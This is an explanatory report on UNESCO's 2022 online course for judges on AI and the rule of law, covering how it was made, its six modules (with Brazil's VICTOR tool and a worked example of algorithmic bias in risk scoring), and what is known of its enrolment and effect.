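# UNESCO's online course on AI and the rule of law for judges

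## How the course was made, and for whom

"AI and the Rule of Law" is a free massive open online course (MOOC) for people who work in justice systems, though anyone may join. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made it with The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on the governance of artificial intelligence, and opened it on 14 March 2022. The course runs in seven languages and has six modules, with a certificate for anyone who completes them all. UNESCO and the University of Oxford have since made another course with nearly the same name, which opened on 27 April 2026, according to CCJ Academy's *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* (2026).

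In its leaflet for the 2022 course, UNESCO defines the rule of law as a principle of governance under which everyone, including the state, answers to laws that are public, equally enforced, independently judged and consistent with international human rights. UNESCO uses "judicial operators" to mean judges, prosecutors, public lawyers and others who carry out the work of a justice system. It defines AI broadly. In *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* (Stankovich, Feldfeber and colleagues, 2023), the term covers systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, for instance by learning, predicting or planning. This includes programs that sort incoming appeals or score a defendant's risk of reoffending.

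Judges who have to rule on AI tools also need to distinguish algorithmic bias from automation bias. Algorithmic bias is a systematic error or difference in a system's output that disadvantages some groups of people. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Even experienced people confuse the two. In a panel discussion, available as the Internet Governance Forum's captioned transcript *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021), the Brazilian federal judge Isabela Ferrari described VICTOR, an AI tool that helps Brazil's Supreme Court decide whether an appeal has enough social relevance to be heard. She said that court staff used to need 44 minutes for this task and that VICTOR needs about five seconds. She objected that nobody told the parties when the court used the tool. She also said that having a civil servant approve each suggestion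 was a weak safeguard because people tend to believe a machine, but she called this tendency algorithmic bias when it is automation bias.

### The Judges' Initiative

The course grew out of the Judges' Initiative, a training programme that, according to UNESCO (2024), began in Latin America in 2013. It first covered freedom of expression, access to information and the safety of journalists. UNESCO chose judges because in many countries they are more independent than other officials, so their rulings can give effect to international standards that a government might ignore. According to the Communication Initiative's *10 Years of UNESCO's Judges' Initiative*, UNESCO ran a pilot in Mexico and then built an online course of five weekly modules, the last of which covered new threats to free expression and touched on AI. By 2023 the programme had produced ten MOOCs and fifteen guides, supported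 a database of more than 2,700 court decisions, and signed eleven agreements with regional human rights courts, supreme courts and other judicial institutions.

When UNESCO turned to AI, it already had a format it had tried with judges, a network of former participants, and courts and judicial schools that could publicize the course.

It is unclear exactly how many people the Initiative had trained by then. IndiaAI, India's national AI portal, reported that when the AI course opened, Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, put the total at over 23,000 judicial operators in 150 countries. Later that year, a speaker in the Internet Governance Forum's *Why Digital Transformation and AI Matter for Justice* (2022) gave a figure of more than 24,000 people in 115 countries. A year later, Stankovich and colleagues gave a figure of over 34,800 people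 in more than 160 countries since 2014, but wrote that the Initiative "involved" them, not that it trained them. The figures are best read as a rough measure of how many people the programme reached, through anything from a workshop to an online course.

### From the idea to the first run

The idea of a course on AI came up at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law held yearly since 2019. UNESCO co-hosted the 2020 edition, which took place online on 16 and 17 November and drew more than 700 people. Kritikos (2021), in *Digital revolution and legal evolution*, an account for the European Parliament's science and technology panel, records that speakers in several sessions called for training in algorithmic literacy. At that point they argued mostly that the public needed it, because people without such knowledge cannot make real use of their right to an explanation, or to redress,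 when a system decides something about them. Prateek Sibal, who led UNESCO's AI project in this area, told the Internet Governance Forum a year later that UNESCO and the other participants had the idea of extending the judges' training to AI at the Roundtable. The conference's organisers also claim some of the credit, listing the course among the practical products of its working groups (The Athens Roundtable, 2022).

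UNESCO also asked judicial operators what they wanted. Of the 1,265 who answered, from 100 countries, 85% said they were interested in learning how AI systems work and how legal systems use them in court administration, in civil and criminal litigation, and in investigations and law enforcement. That is a large response for a survey of this profession, but according to Stankovich and colleagues, the survey involved members of the Initiative's alumni network, who had already shown an interest in UNESCO's training. The 85% is good evidence that a course would find an audience but weak evidence about what it should contain, because a question about interest cannot show what judges already knew or which gaps did most harm in their courts.

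Sources disagree on the date of the survey. Stankovich and colleagues place it in 2022. The organisers of UNESCO's panel at the 2021 forum place it in 2020, in a session plan published by the Internet Governance Forum (2021), and give the number of respondents as 1,200, presumably the same figure rounded. The earlier date is much more likely, since the plan was for a December 2021 meeting and Stankovich and colleagues themselves write that UNESCO developed the course after the survey. It is unclear whether UNESCO sent out its questions before or after the Roundtable of November 2020.

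In November 2021, when work on the course was well advanced, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Among other things, it urges states to strengthen their judiciaries' ability to decide cases that involve AI. Later UNESCO documents present the AI programme for judges as a follow-up to the Recommendation. That is a fair description of the programme's mandate, but the idea for the course came a year before the Recommendation was adopted.

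The course formally launched on 6 December 2021 at the next Athens Roundtable, and registration opened at about the same time. UNESCO's announcement, preserved in Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI*, described a six-week first run starting on 14 March 2022, followed by self-directed study with the materials left online. In October 2023 the International Association of Universities was still directing readers to the sign-up page. The learning platform atingi has also published the first module as a separate self-paced course of 45 to 60 minutes, under an open licence.

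The first run ended about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made the public familiar with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The course's makers were therefore thinking mainly of systems that search, sort, score and predict.

### Who did what, and who paid

UNESCO and The Future Society developed the course. Three other bodies are credited in wording that varies from "in collaboration with" to "with the support of"; IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law* uses the latter. The credits do not specify who did what, but other records make some of the roles fairly clear.

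UNESCO contributed the Judges' Initiative, with its alumni and survey. The Future Society contributed the Athens Roundtable, which it had co-founded and where the course was conceived and launched. The National Judicial College in Reno, Nevada, hosted the course on its website, where participants registered and took it. Hosting fit the college's own work, because it trains judges and was preparing its own first week-long course on AI at the same time.

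Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre that studies the information society, is part of NIC.br, the Brazilian Network Information Center. Cetic.br's coordinator for technical cooperation, Ana Laura Martinez, told the 2021 forum that the centre had joined UNESCO in developing the course. She particularly wanted the course to raise the problem of measuring how much AI the judiciary uses. Courts and governments have poor data on this because AI changes fast and is often hidden in other software. The session plan also mentions a second version of the training, which Cetic.br and NIC.br were to develop with UNESCO and others.

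The role of IEEE SA, the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the least clear. NYU School of Law's *2021 Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2021) shows that it co-hosted the 2021 Roundtable, and UNESCO's announcement and the IAU listing both credit it as a partner in the course. But the summary in the Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2022) names the other four bodies and not IEEE SA. A modest advisory role would fit both the credit and the omission, but this is a guess.

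The money for the 2022 course came from UNESCO's Multi Donor Programme on Freedom of Expression and Safety of Journalists, whose title matches the original subject of the Judges' Initiative almost word for word, and from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded. The European Commission does not appear among the course's funders, but it paid for the later *Global Toolkit* and has since become an important funder of UNESCO's work on AI and the courts.

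### What the course was meant to fix

Two of the partners explained their aims at the Internet Governance Forum on 7 December 2021, the day after the launch. Nicolas Miailhe, founder and president of The Future Society, described two gaps, the first of which was between education and training. He said judges needed a common basic understanding before they could go on to expert training in using AI tools in actual civil and criminal cases. He divided that basic understanding into three parts: AI and the rule of law, AI in the service of the rule of law, and the rule of law as it applies to AI.

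The second gap was between principles and practice. Miailhe expected a mix of company codes, technical standards and legislation to govern AI, and pointed out that when these fail or conflict, the dispute goes to a judge. Judges would therefore have to apply rules that were still being developed, and know which matters belonged to regulators or administrators instead. He called the online course only a first step.

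Benes Aldana, a judge and the president of the National Judicial College, argued that lawsuits about AI were inevitable. In his examples, a medical system misses a diagnosis or discriminates when it ranks patients for scarce treatment. A driverless car kills someone, and the court has to decide whether the owner, the manufacturer, the software developers or the data supplier is liable. Someone sues for defamation over AI-generated text, or a party offers a video as evidence and the other side calls it a fake. Aldana also worried about the tools that American courts themselves use around sentencing, and named algorithmic bias as the most critical challenge. His underlying reason, given in UNESCO's announcement, was that court decisions are legitimate in a democracy only as long as the public accepts that they are fair.

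### The design

The makers kept the course introductory. It requires no technical knowledge, though atingi says a good understanding of judicial processes helps. A subject expert leads each module, with one to three guest speakers. The introductory level fits Miailhe's order of work, which puts common understanding before expertise, and suits an audience that ranges from supreme court judges to social workers.

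That audience was a deliberate choice. Judges and prosecutors come first in UNESCO's stated objectives, but the leaflet also invites policymakers, academics, social workers and non-profit organisations. Sibal gave one argument for including people other than judges when he told the forum that courts can develop case law on AI only if lawyers bring the cases. The European Commission's catalogue of legal training also recommends the course to court staff, mediators, interpreters and translators. The catalogue uses a different title, "Upholding the Rule of Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", but the European Commission's *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course* describes six modules and seven languages, which leaves little doubt that it is the same course.

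The course is available in the six official languages of the United Nations (English, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic) and in Portuguese, probably because of the Brazilian partner. UNESCO sees translation as a way to reach judges its programmes have tended to miss. Its ten-year review of the Judges' Initiative found that the initiative's reach was weakest in Asia and the Pacific and in the Arab States, and proposed materials in more languages as part of the remedy.

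The choice of speakers and cases also reflects the wish to reach beyond Europe and North America. UNESCO argued at the Paris Peace Forum that the Global South would benefit from AI in justice only if its judges had support in upholding the rule of law. The course therefore uses examples from India, Brazil, Senegal and Kenya. Its speakers include sitting judges of supreme courts and human rights courts, as well as legal and technical experts. Marielza Oliveira, a UNESCO director, gave the number of speakers as 21, from 14 countries, in the announcement. IndiaAI gave the number as 20 after the course opened.

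The limit UNESCO set on the subject matters much more. The course covers the use of AI in justice systems and what AI means for human rights, ethics and governance as they arise in judges' work. The leaflet expressly excludes AI's effect on substantive law (the rules that determine who owes what to whom) and the question of whether legal doctrine has to change. This is sensible for a course that serves every legal system, since Nevada's negligence law is of little use to a judge in Dakar. But it excludes much of what Aldana described, including the missed diagnosis, the defamatory text and the driverless car. He told the forum that his college would cover driverless cars in its own week-long course.

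## What the six modules teach

UNESCO's leaflet lists two subjects. Modules 1 to 3 deal mainly with the use of AI in justice systems, and modules 5 and 6 with human rights, ethics and governance. Module 4, on algorithmic bias, belongs to both, because a court may use a biased tool itself or hear a dispute about one.

In every module, learners watch video lectures by experts and can download the transcripts and slides. The European Commission also lists lecture summaries, examples of AI in use, recommended readings and short assessments. All six modules are available on atingi as separate short courses, each with a final quiz and a certificate. Together they take between four and a half and six hours, which is very little for subjects of this size.

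The public course descriptions give the aims and main topics of every module but name only two cases, both in module 3. They list India, Brazil, Senegal and Kenya as sources of examples without describing the examples. A judicial school would have to watch the lectures to find out which tools and rulings these are, whether the speakers disagree, and how hard the quizzes are.

### Module 1: why digital change matters to courts

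The first module explains why judges should care about AI. According to atingi's description, courts are adopting AI themselves, and its spread through the rest of society affects judges' work in upholding the rule of law. The topics include worldwide trends, technology in the judiciary, AI and access to justice in Africa, and access problems that arose during the pandemic. UNESCO notes in a text for judges that AI has existed for decades but that courts and police began using it only recently. Many judges therefore trained and built their careers without it.

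None of the six module descriptions lists how AI systems work as a topic, although this was the first subject in UNESCO's survey question about what judicial operators wanted to learn. The lectures may well explain it anyway. Judge Isabela Ferrari argued at the 2021 forum that judges should start with this subject, because otherwise they cannot know what to ask of a developer. Her example was the choice between a decision tree and a neural network. A decision tree is a series of simple questions that a person can follow. A neural network calculates its result using a very large number of numerical settings learned from data, and even its makers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. A judge who knows the difference can ask why the developer did not use the more transparent method.

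### Module 2: adopting AI, and using it in investigations

The second module covers the benefits and risks of AI in justice systems and how judicial operators can assess them. The benefits that atingi lists are more effective services, better access to justice and lower costs. The module then covers civil and criminal investigations, including law enforcement.

Brazil's VICTOR system illustrates both the benefits and the risks. This account comes from Ferrari's talk at the forum and from Brazilian sources. The public description of module 2 does not mention VICTOR, though the system is an obvious candidate for the course's Brazilian example.

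Brazil's Supreme Court hears an ordinary constitutional appeal only if it raises a question that matters beyond the parties, a requirement called general repercussion. The court adds each question it recognises to a list of topics, and staff compare new appeals with the list. In a master's thesis on VICTOR, Coelho explains that Brazil created the requirement in 2004 partly to limit the number of appeals, but that checking each appeal against it became a huge job.

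VICTOR does part of that job. According to *Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023), it first turns scanned pages into text and finds where each document begins and ends. It then picks out the five kinds of document that matter most, such as the appeal itself and the judgment under appeal. Finally, it checks whether the case fits any of the topics it can recognise and suggests one or more of them to the staff. It does not draft anything. Its developers trained it on 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017 and on only the 27 most frequent topics.

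Ferrari told the Internet Governance Forum that much of the 44 minutes staff used to spend on this work went on finding the right documents, since files arrive from courts all over Brazil in different formats. Salomão and colleagues, whose team began visiting the courts in 2022, confirm her figure of about five seconds for VICTOR. But they report that the court could not yet measure any significant gain in productivity, because staff reviewed VICTOR's suggestions the same way as appeals handled without it. Ferrari therefore compares the time a person took for the whole task with the time VICTOR takes for its part.

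Such tools may still save work. The same researchers report that at another Brazilian court, the Superior Court of Justice, a tool called Athos helps six people do sorting that used to take 32, and do it better. This is the court's own account, but it covers the whole task.

The hope is that VICTOR will save time, but Ferrari worries about automation bias, that staff will accept whatever it suggests. Staff can reduce that risk by checking every suggestion as carefully as before, but then the court saves little time. A judge assessing a tool like this should compare how often staff reject its suggestions with how often it is wrong. If it is wrong in 20% of cases and staff overrule it in 2%, they are missing most of its errors.

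VICTOR was still in use according to the latest account, *Entrevista com o Professor Rodrigo Canalli sobre o uso da inteligência artificial* (Canalli, 2026), an interview that grew out of an event in November 2024. Canalli, who used to head the Supreme Court's AI unit, said that the court first developed the system with the University of Brasília and that its own staff now maintain it. He put its accuracy at over 80% and said that two teams review every suggestion. Ferrari described VICTOR in 2021 as still being tested, but Salomão and colleagues date its introduction to 2020 and list it as in production. The court may have been using and testing it at the same time.

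At just over 80% accuracy, VICTOR would leave staff up to one suggestion in five to correct. If it misses a topic, staff lose some time. A wrong match that nobody notices is more serious, because the court may send the appeal back without considering what was different about it. Canalli gave no figure for how often the two teams overrule the system.

Ferrari's other objection, that the court did not tell the parties when it used VICTOR, is also unresolved. Brazil's National Council of Justice issued new rules on AI in March 2025. They require courts to log their use of AI internally, but mentioning it in a decision is optional. Canalli notes that the rules influence the Supreme Court but do not bind it.

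As an example from civil investigations, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society told the forum about electronic discovery, in which software searches large collections of documents for evidence that one side must hand to the other. He worried that a large corporation could use it to overwhelm a small opponent. He proposed giving judges open, agreed tests of how well the software performs, so that they could help the parties settle on a fair method. Ferrari wanted courts to be most cautious in criminal matters, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom. She was much more comfortable with AI that finds precedents or spots repeated lawsuits.

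### Module 3: online courts

The third module explains what online courts are, how they have developed over the past few decades, and how the COVID-19 pandemic affected them. It also covers online dispute resolution, in which the parties try to settle their dispute online, sometimes without a judge. atingi lists the technological, economic, legal and socio-ethical limits on the use of AI in courts among the module's topics. The two case studies are the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, and China's smart courts.

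The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 and handles small claims, condominium disputes and some road accident claims. A user starts with an online questionnaire that explains the law and the available options. The two sides then try to agree, and a human adjudicator decides the case if they can't. China's smart courts are a much larger project. Chinese courts have put filing, hearings and records online across the country, and use AI for tasks such as finding similar cases and helping draft documents.

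The two cases show that moving a court online and using AI are separate questions, though people often confuse them. British Columbia moved almost the whole procedure online but left the decisions to people and made little use of AI. Ferrari supported online courts more because of delays than because of AI. She said that some Brazilian lawsuits take 30 years or more.

Both cases have changed since the course opened. Since January 2024, the Canadian tribunal has also handled claims over intimate images shared without consent. In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court encouraged courts to use more AI but said that AI results are only for reference and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. A teacher using module 3 would need to add these changes.

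### Module 4: algorithmic bias

The fourth module defines algorithmic bias and covers where it comes from, what risks it creates for justice and how it relates to inequality. Learners should also come to understand fairness and transparency, according to atingi. The description does not name any tool or case.

At the forum, Ferrari traced bias to the way people program a system and the data it learns from. Canalli adds a difficulty particular to courts. Developers need correct answers to test a system against, but these may be hard to establish because courts disagree about the law and legal language is ambiguous.

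It is unclear whether the module on algorithmic bias also covers automation bias. After Ferrari mixed up the two terms at the forum, the moderator, UNESCO's Vanessa Dreier, replied that one of the six modules covered algorithmic bias. The written session report from the Internet Governance Forum (2021) repeats the mix-up. The two problems need different remedies, since better data may reduce algorithmic bias but will not make a clerk more sceptical of a system's output.

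The following example is made up and does not come from the course. A tool flags defendants it predicts will reoffend, and a court later compares the tool's predictions with what happened in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged defendants who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
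| Flagged defendants who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Precision: share of flagged defendants who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool catches | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders the tool wrongly flags | 40% | 10% |

The vendor can truthfully say that the tool treats the groups alike, because a flagged defendant in either group has a 60% chance of reoffending, and the tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each. But a defendant who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The tool wrongly flags 200 of 500 such defendants in A and 80 of 800 in B.

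Nobody has to have designed the tool badly for this to happen. It follows from the different rates of reoffending:

Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × share of reoffenders caught × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags)

For group A this is 500/500 × 0.6 × 200/300, or 40%. For group B it is 200/800 × 0.6 × 80/120, or 10%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the first. If the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool flags some people correctly and others wrongly, it cannot equalise all three percentages.

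Suppose the court required the tool to wrongly flag only 10% of non-reoffenders in group A too, or 50 people. To keep precision at 60%, the tool could then flag only 125 people in A, of whom 75 would reoffend. It would catch 15% of A's reoffenders instead of 60%. Choosing between these results is a matter of law and values as much as statistics.

A judge who sees figures like these should first ask for each group's error rates, including the rate among people who did not reoffend, because a single figure for accuracy or precision hides the difference between groups. The judge can also ask how many of the people the tool did not flag reoffend. In group A, 200 of those 500 people reoffend, or 40%, compared with 60% of those flagged. In group B, the rates are 10% and 60%. A flag is therefore much less informative about defendants in group A, even though the tool's precision is the same for both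 groups.

The judge should also ask what the vendor counted as reoffending. If it counted new arrests, and the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the gap between 500 and 200 may reflect policing rather than behaviour. The judge also needs to know what happens to people who are flagged. Wrongly offering someone a support programme does far less harm than wrongly keeping them in prison, so a difference in error rates that is tolerable in the first case may be unlawful in the second. The defence should be able to see and contest the figures. Even then, the judge has to decide about one defendant, while the 60% figure describes flagged people as a group.

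### Module 5: human rights

The fifth module is the closest to UNESCO's earlier training for judges, which began with freedom of expression. According to atingi, it covers the rights to freedom of opinion and expression, equality, and privacy. The main applications it discusses are surveillance, facial recognition and filter bubbles. It also covers the legal difficulties of protecting these rights.

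Facial recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces. It raises privacy questions when the police scan everyone who walks through a square, and equality questions if the system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. It may also affect expression, since people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest. A judiciary can respond by limiting its own use of the technology. Canalli says that under Brazil's 2025 rules, courts may use facial recognition only with the National Council of Justice's express permission.

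A filter bubble forms when a website or app chooses what to show people based on what they liked before, so they see fewer opposing views. Filter bubbles are harder for a court to address than facial recognition. Facial recognition cases often involve an identifiable person whom the police stopped or arrested, but someone in a filter bubble may not know what the system left out and would struggle to prove harm.

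Privacy law also bears on VICTOR. Brazil's data protection law entitles people to learn the criteria behind automated decisions that affect their interests. Canalli points out that the law is still unsettled on what counts as a fully automated decision, when a person has a right to human review, and what explanation would be adequate. If a clerk approves a machine's suggestion after a glance, a court could reasonably rule either way on whether a human made the decision.

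### Module 6: ethics, governance and accountability

The last module is about "Responsible AI", a broad term for principles and practices meant to keep AI ethical and accountable. It covers new governance initiatives and their effect on justice, including in African justice systems. The atingi description also mentions ways to measure AI's impact in the judiciary, a subject that the Brazilian partner, Cetic.br, particularly wanted in the course. Module 1 also covers Africa, under access to justice, but the course descriptions don't include the names of the countries whose rules or institutions the lecturers discuss.

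According to the European Commission's summary, the module also covers how people in the justice system can put AI principles into practice. This is the hard part, because almost everyone accepts principles like fairness and transparency, but people disagree about what those principles require of a court. The Brazilian rules, which are much newer than the course, include some concrete requirements. As Canalli describes them, a court must check a model for discriminatory bias before approving it, and must stop using it if the bias cannot be removed. The court must also document the system's purpose and risks and keep it open to audit. An AI tool may not replace a judge's deliberation or issue binding decisions on its own.

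This module is probably the most out of date. When UNESCO launched the course, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal and the Council of Europe was preparing its treaty on AI. In 2024 the EU adopted the Act and the treaty opened for signature. The module's general principles will have held up better than any account of pending legislation.

### What the course leaves out by design

The course does not set out to teach who owns what an AI system creates or who is liable for the harm it causes, because UNESCO excluded AI's effect on substantive law. When someone at the forum asked about intellectual property, Ferrari gave the example of a perfume designed by an algorithm. The programmer might own the perfume, but many people may have written parts of the software. Ferrari said she did not know the answer, and that judges accustomed to having answers now had only questions.

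The exclusion still allows some case law. UNESCO's objectives include cases in which AI affects human rights, so a ruling on police surveillance fits the course, but one on a defective product does not. The exclusion also does not explain every gap. Rules of evidence are generally procedural, so the course could cover how to handle a video that may be fake, but none of the six module descriptions lists this topic. The 2026 course does cover whether to admit AI-generated evidence, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI, Justice*.

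British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, one of the course's case studies, has since ruled on a question of the kind the course excludes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a passenger had relied on wrong information about fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay damages. Module 3 can help a judge understand how such a tribunal works, but the ruling rests on the law of negligence, which the course does not teach.

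## Who enrolled, and what is known of the effect

In the first year of the 2022 course, UNESCO counted about 4,400 people who had signed up or taken part in some way. By May 2024 the count was nearly 6,000. UNESCO and its partners give no completion figure alongside any of the counts, and no measure of what learners gained.

### The published counts

The earliest figure is in a workshop proposal that the Internet Governance Forum published for its 2022 meeting. In it, UNESCO and The Future Society wrote that over 4,400 judicial operators from over 140 countries had "registered" for the course and, further down, that the course had "engaged" the same number of "individuals". At the workshop, on 30 November 2022, UNESCO's Tawfik Jelassi said that over 4,500 judges, prosecutors and other judicial operators had enrolled and were "following it throughout".

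The European Commission's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, an undated profile on the Commission's training platform for legal professionals, gives a higher figure of over 5,900 judicial operators "reached" by UNESCO in 142 countries. The latest figure is from 29 May 2024, when Jelassi said that close to 6,000 people took part, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024).

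| Date | People | Wording | Countries | Source |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| 2022, before the workshop | over 4,400 | "registered", "engaged" | over 140 | IGF |
| 30 November 2022 | over 4,500 | "enrolled", "following it throughout" | not given | Internet Governance Forum |
| Undated, probably about 2024 | over 5,900 | "reached" | 142 | European Commission |
| 29 May 2024 | close to 6,000 | "took part" | not given | Digital Watch |

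Jelassi said both of his figures were for the course's first run, but they can't both be right. The larger one is probably a running total that includes people who joined later. The Commission's profile likely dates from around May 2024, because it gives the same total for the whole Judges' Initiative, 36,000 people, that Jelassi used that month. Adding the 5,900 to the 36,000 may count many people twice, since UNESCO promoted the AI course to its former participants.

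If these figures are running totals, enrolment grew by about a third after 2022 while the number of countries hardly changed, so almost all the later learners came from countries already represented.

The wording matters more than the differences between the numbers. A judge who signs up, watches one lecture and never comes back has registered and enrolled. UNESCO could fairly say it had reached her, and perhaps that she took part, but she hasn't completed the course. Taken literally, "following it throughout" would mean that hardly anyone dropped out. That is very unlikely, and in their proposal for the same workshop, the organisers hoped that more people would complete the six modules.

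The totals are ordinary for a free online course in law. About 5,000 people took part in UNESCO's English-only course on freedom of expression in 2021, according to *UNESCO, Oxford University Conclude Online Course for Judicial Actors on Free Expression* by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group. The group's *Over 8,000 Enrolled in the UNESCO-Oxford Massive Open Online Course* (2023) reports that a new version in seven languages drew more than 8,000. A national body can attract similar numbers. The Law Society of Ireland counted 6,455 registrations for a five-week AI course open to anyone, according to its *Record demand for Law Society’s AI course*. Those registrants came from 84 countries, however, so UNESCO's AI course stands out for its geographical spread.

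### Who the learners were

Anyone could join the course, so some of the learners UNESCO calls judicial operators probably weren't. UNESCO has used the term loosely before. After the 2021 course, Media Rights Agenda reported that the Judges' Initiative had trained 23,000 judicial actors and civil society representatives from 150 countries. When the AI course opened the next year, Jelassi gave almost the same total and described everyone in it as a judicial operator.

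None of the published counts is broken down by profession, country or language, so a court can't tell whether the learners were mostly judges or mostly law students. It also can't tell whether offering the course in seven languages brought in more people from the Arab States and from Asia and the Pacific, where UNESCO's earlier training had been weakest.

The average is about 42 learners per country (5,900 ÷ 142), but little can be inferred from it about any particular country. Forty-two people might be most of the judges in a small island state but would be a tiny fraction of those in India or Brazil. The learners were probably also spread unevenly across countries. If ten countries supplied half of them, the other 132 would average only about 22 each.

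A comparable course had a similar imbalance. The Global Campus of Human Rights, a network that teaches human rights, ran a free online course on AI and human rights with three partner institutions in February and March 2025. The course awarded 309 certificates in 108 countries, according to the network's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to AI*. That averages about three per country, but Italy had 33.

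### How many may have finished

UNESCO or the National Judicial College, which hosted the course, should be able to find out how many people completed it by counting the certificates. A judicial school considering the course could ask them for the number.

Until then, the Global Campus course offers a rough guide. Of its 1,491 participants, 309 earned a certificate, or 20.7%. The organisers had aimed for 10% and called the result a record for their online courses. The following calculation applies both rates to UNESCO's 5,900 and is an illustration, since the true rate is unknown:

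| Assumed completion rate | People who would have finished | Average per country |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10%, the Global Campus of Human Rights target | 590 | 4 |
| 20.7%, its actual result | about 1,220 | 9 |

UNESCO's course is much shorter, so it may have done better than this. It takes about six hours at most, if every module is as long as the first one on atingi, while the Global Campus asked for at least five hours a week for five weeks. But UNESCO's total may include people who had only just signed up, and the Global Campus's 1,491 may exclude people who registered but never started.

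Even by the higher estimate, only a handful of people in most countries would have finished the course. That could still be valuable if they included the people who train other judges, but the published counts do not show who finished.

### What evidence there is of an effect

Evaluators of training usually look at four levels, which the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in the 1950s: how learners reacted, what they learned, what they then did differently at work, and what changed in their organisation as a result. For judges, the last level means changes in the courts, such as better safeguards when a court buys an AI tool. Enrolment shows only that people were interested, so it doesn't measure any of the four levels.

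There is little evidence of how learners reacted to the course. Jelassi told the Internet Governance Forum in 2022 that a few had emailed him to say they had completed it after 36 or 48 hours. He was impressed and concluded that they had studied almost full-time, but if the course takes about six hours, a judge could finish it in two evenings. These learners were pleased enough to write to a senior UN official, so they are unlikely to be typical.

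The course includes quizzes, but there are no published results on what participants learned. A certificate from atingi shows that the person could answer some questions right after the lectures, but not what they knew beforehand or would remember six months later.

The Global Campus surveyed its learners at the start and end of the course. The share who rated their general knowledge of the subject as very good or excellent rose from 12.6% to 59%, but many people who answered the first survey had left before the second. If people who already knew the subject were more likely to stay, the share would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

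Dropout alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large, however. If all 1,491 participants answered the first survey and only the 309 who earned certificates answered the second, about 188 people rated themselves highly at the start and 182 at the end. For dropout to account for the whole change, nearly all of the 188 would have had to finish, compared with about one in ten of everyone else. So the learners probably did come to feel better informed. Their ratings don't show whether they could spot a flawed AI tool, since people often misjudge their own knowledge. The learners were also not mainly judges, and about a third were students or researchers.

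None of the accounts of UNESCO's course describes a learner changing how they work. *Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024) reports a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 44% of judicial operators used AI tools for work, while only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. These figures describe the profession in general, not the people who took the course.

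The course may also not be enough on its own to change behaviour. In the *Global Toolkit*, which UNESCO published as the course's successor, Stankovich and colleagues warn that a basic understanding of human rights standards may not be enough to make people act on them. They recommend practice during the training and planned follow-up afterwards. One skill they want judges to practise is assessing an AI system's risks to decide whether a court should use it at all, instead of adopting it first and trying to limit the harm later. Video lectures and short quizzes offer little practice of this kind.

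Stankovich and colleagues also set a demanding standard for evaluation. They would count any change towards better respect for human rights that can plausibly be attributed to the training, whether among learners, in their organisations or in society. This covers behaviour and results in the courts. None of the published accounts of the 2022 course reports such a change.

The closest thing to an institutional effect is another training course, in India, and the figure given for it is again enrolment. *UNESCO Toolkit for AI & Rule of Law Revolutionizes Legal Education Globally* (Asia Education Review, 2025) reports that NALSAR University launched an eight-week course called "Artificial Intelligence, Law and Justice", which was inspired by UNESCO's training and drew over 4,200 participants. The credit may belong more to the *Global Toolkit* than to the 2022 course, since NALSAR's vice-chancellor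 and one of its professors were among the toolkit's reviewers.

At the 2022 Internet Governance Forum, UNESCO's speakers drew lessons from the course, a survey and a regional meeting in Africa. According to an event report on the session, they concluded that all three branches of government urgently needed training in AI, and that many AI tools relied on poor African data that left out local languages. These conclusions don't show whether the course had met any of the need for training.

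### Reception

IndiaAI, which promoted the course, called it the "world's first" global online course on AI and the rule of law. Jelassi was more careful at the 2022 forum, where he said it was certainly the first of its kind in the UN system and "maybe" the first from any international organisation. His narrower claim is easier to believe, but neither claim is evidence of the course's quality.

Most of the coverage repeated what the organisers had said. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, carried UNESCO's announcement, and the International Association of Universities listed the course using the organisers' description. The Paris Peace Forum included the course among its 2022 projects but gave no results.

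Reuse is a better sign because it takes some effort. atingi rebuilt the modules for its own platform, though the open licence meant it didn't need UNESCO's approval. Its contact for the course is at Germany's development agency, GIZ. The European Commission lists the course in its training catalogue but does not rate it.

None of this is an independent review, and none of it contains criticism. According to Digital Watch, Caitlin Kraft-Buchman, who runs an alliance for inclusive algorithms, praised "this wonderful course" at UNESCO's May 2024 event. But her network had funded a tool for a criminal court in Buenos Aires that she said the course used as an example, and by "course" she may have meant the *Global Toolkit*.

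### How to test the course

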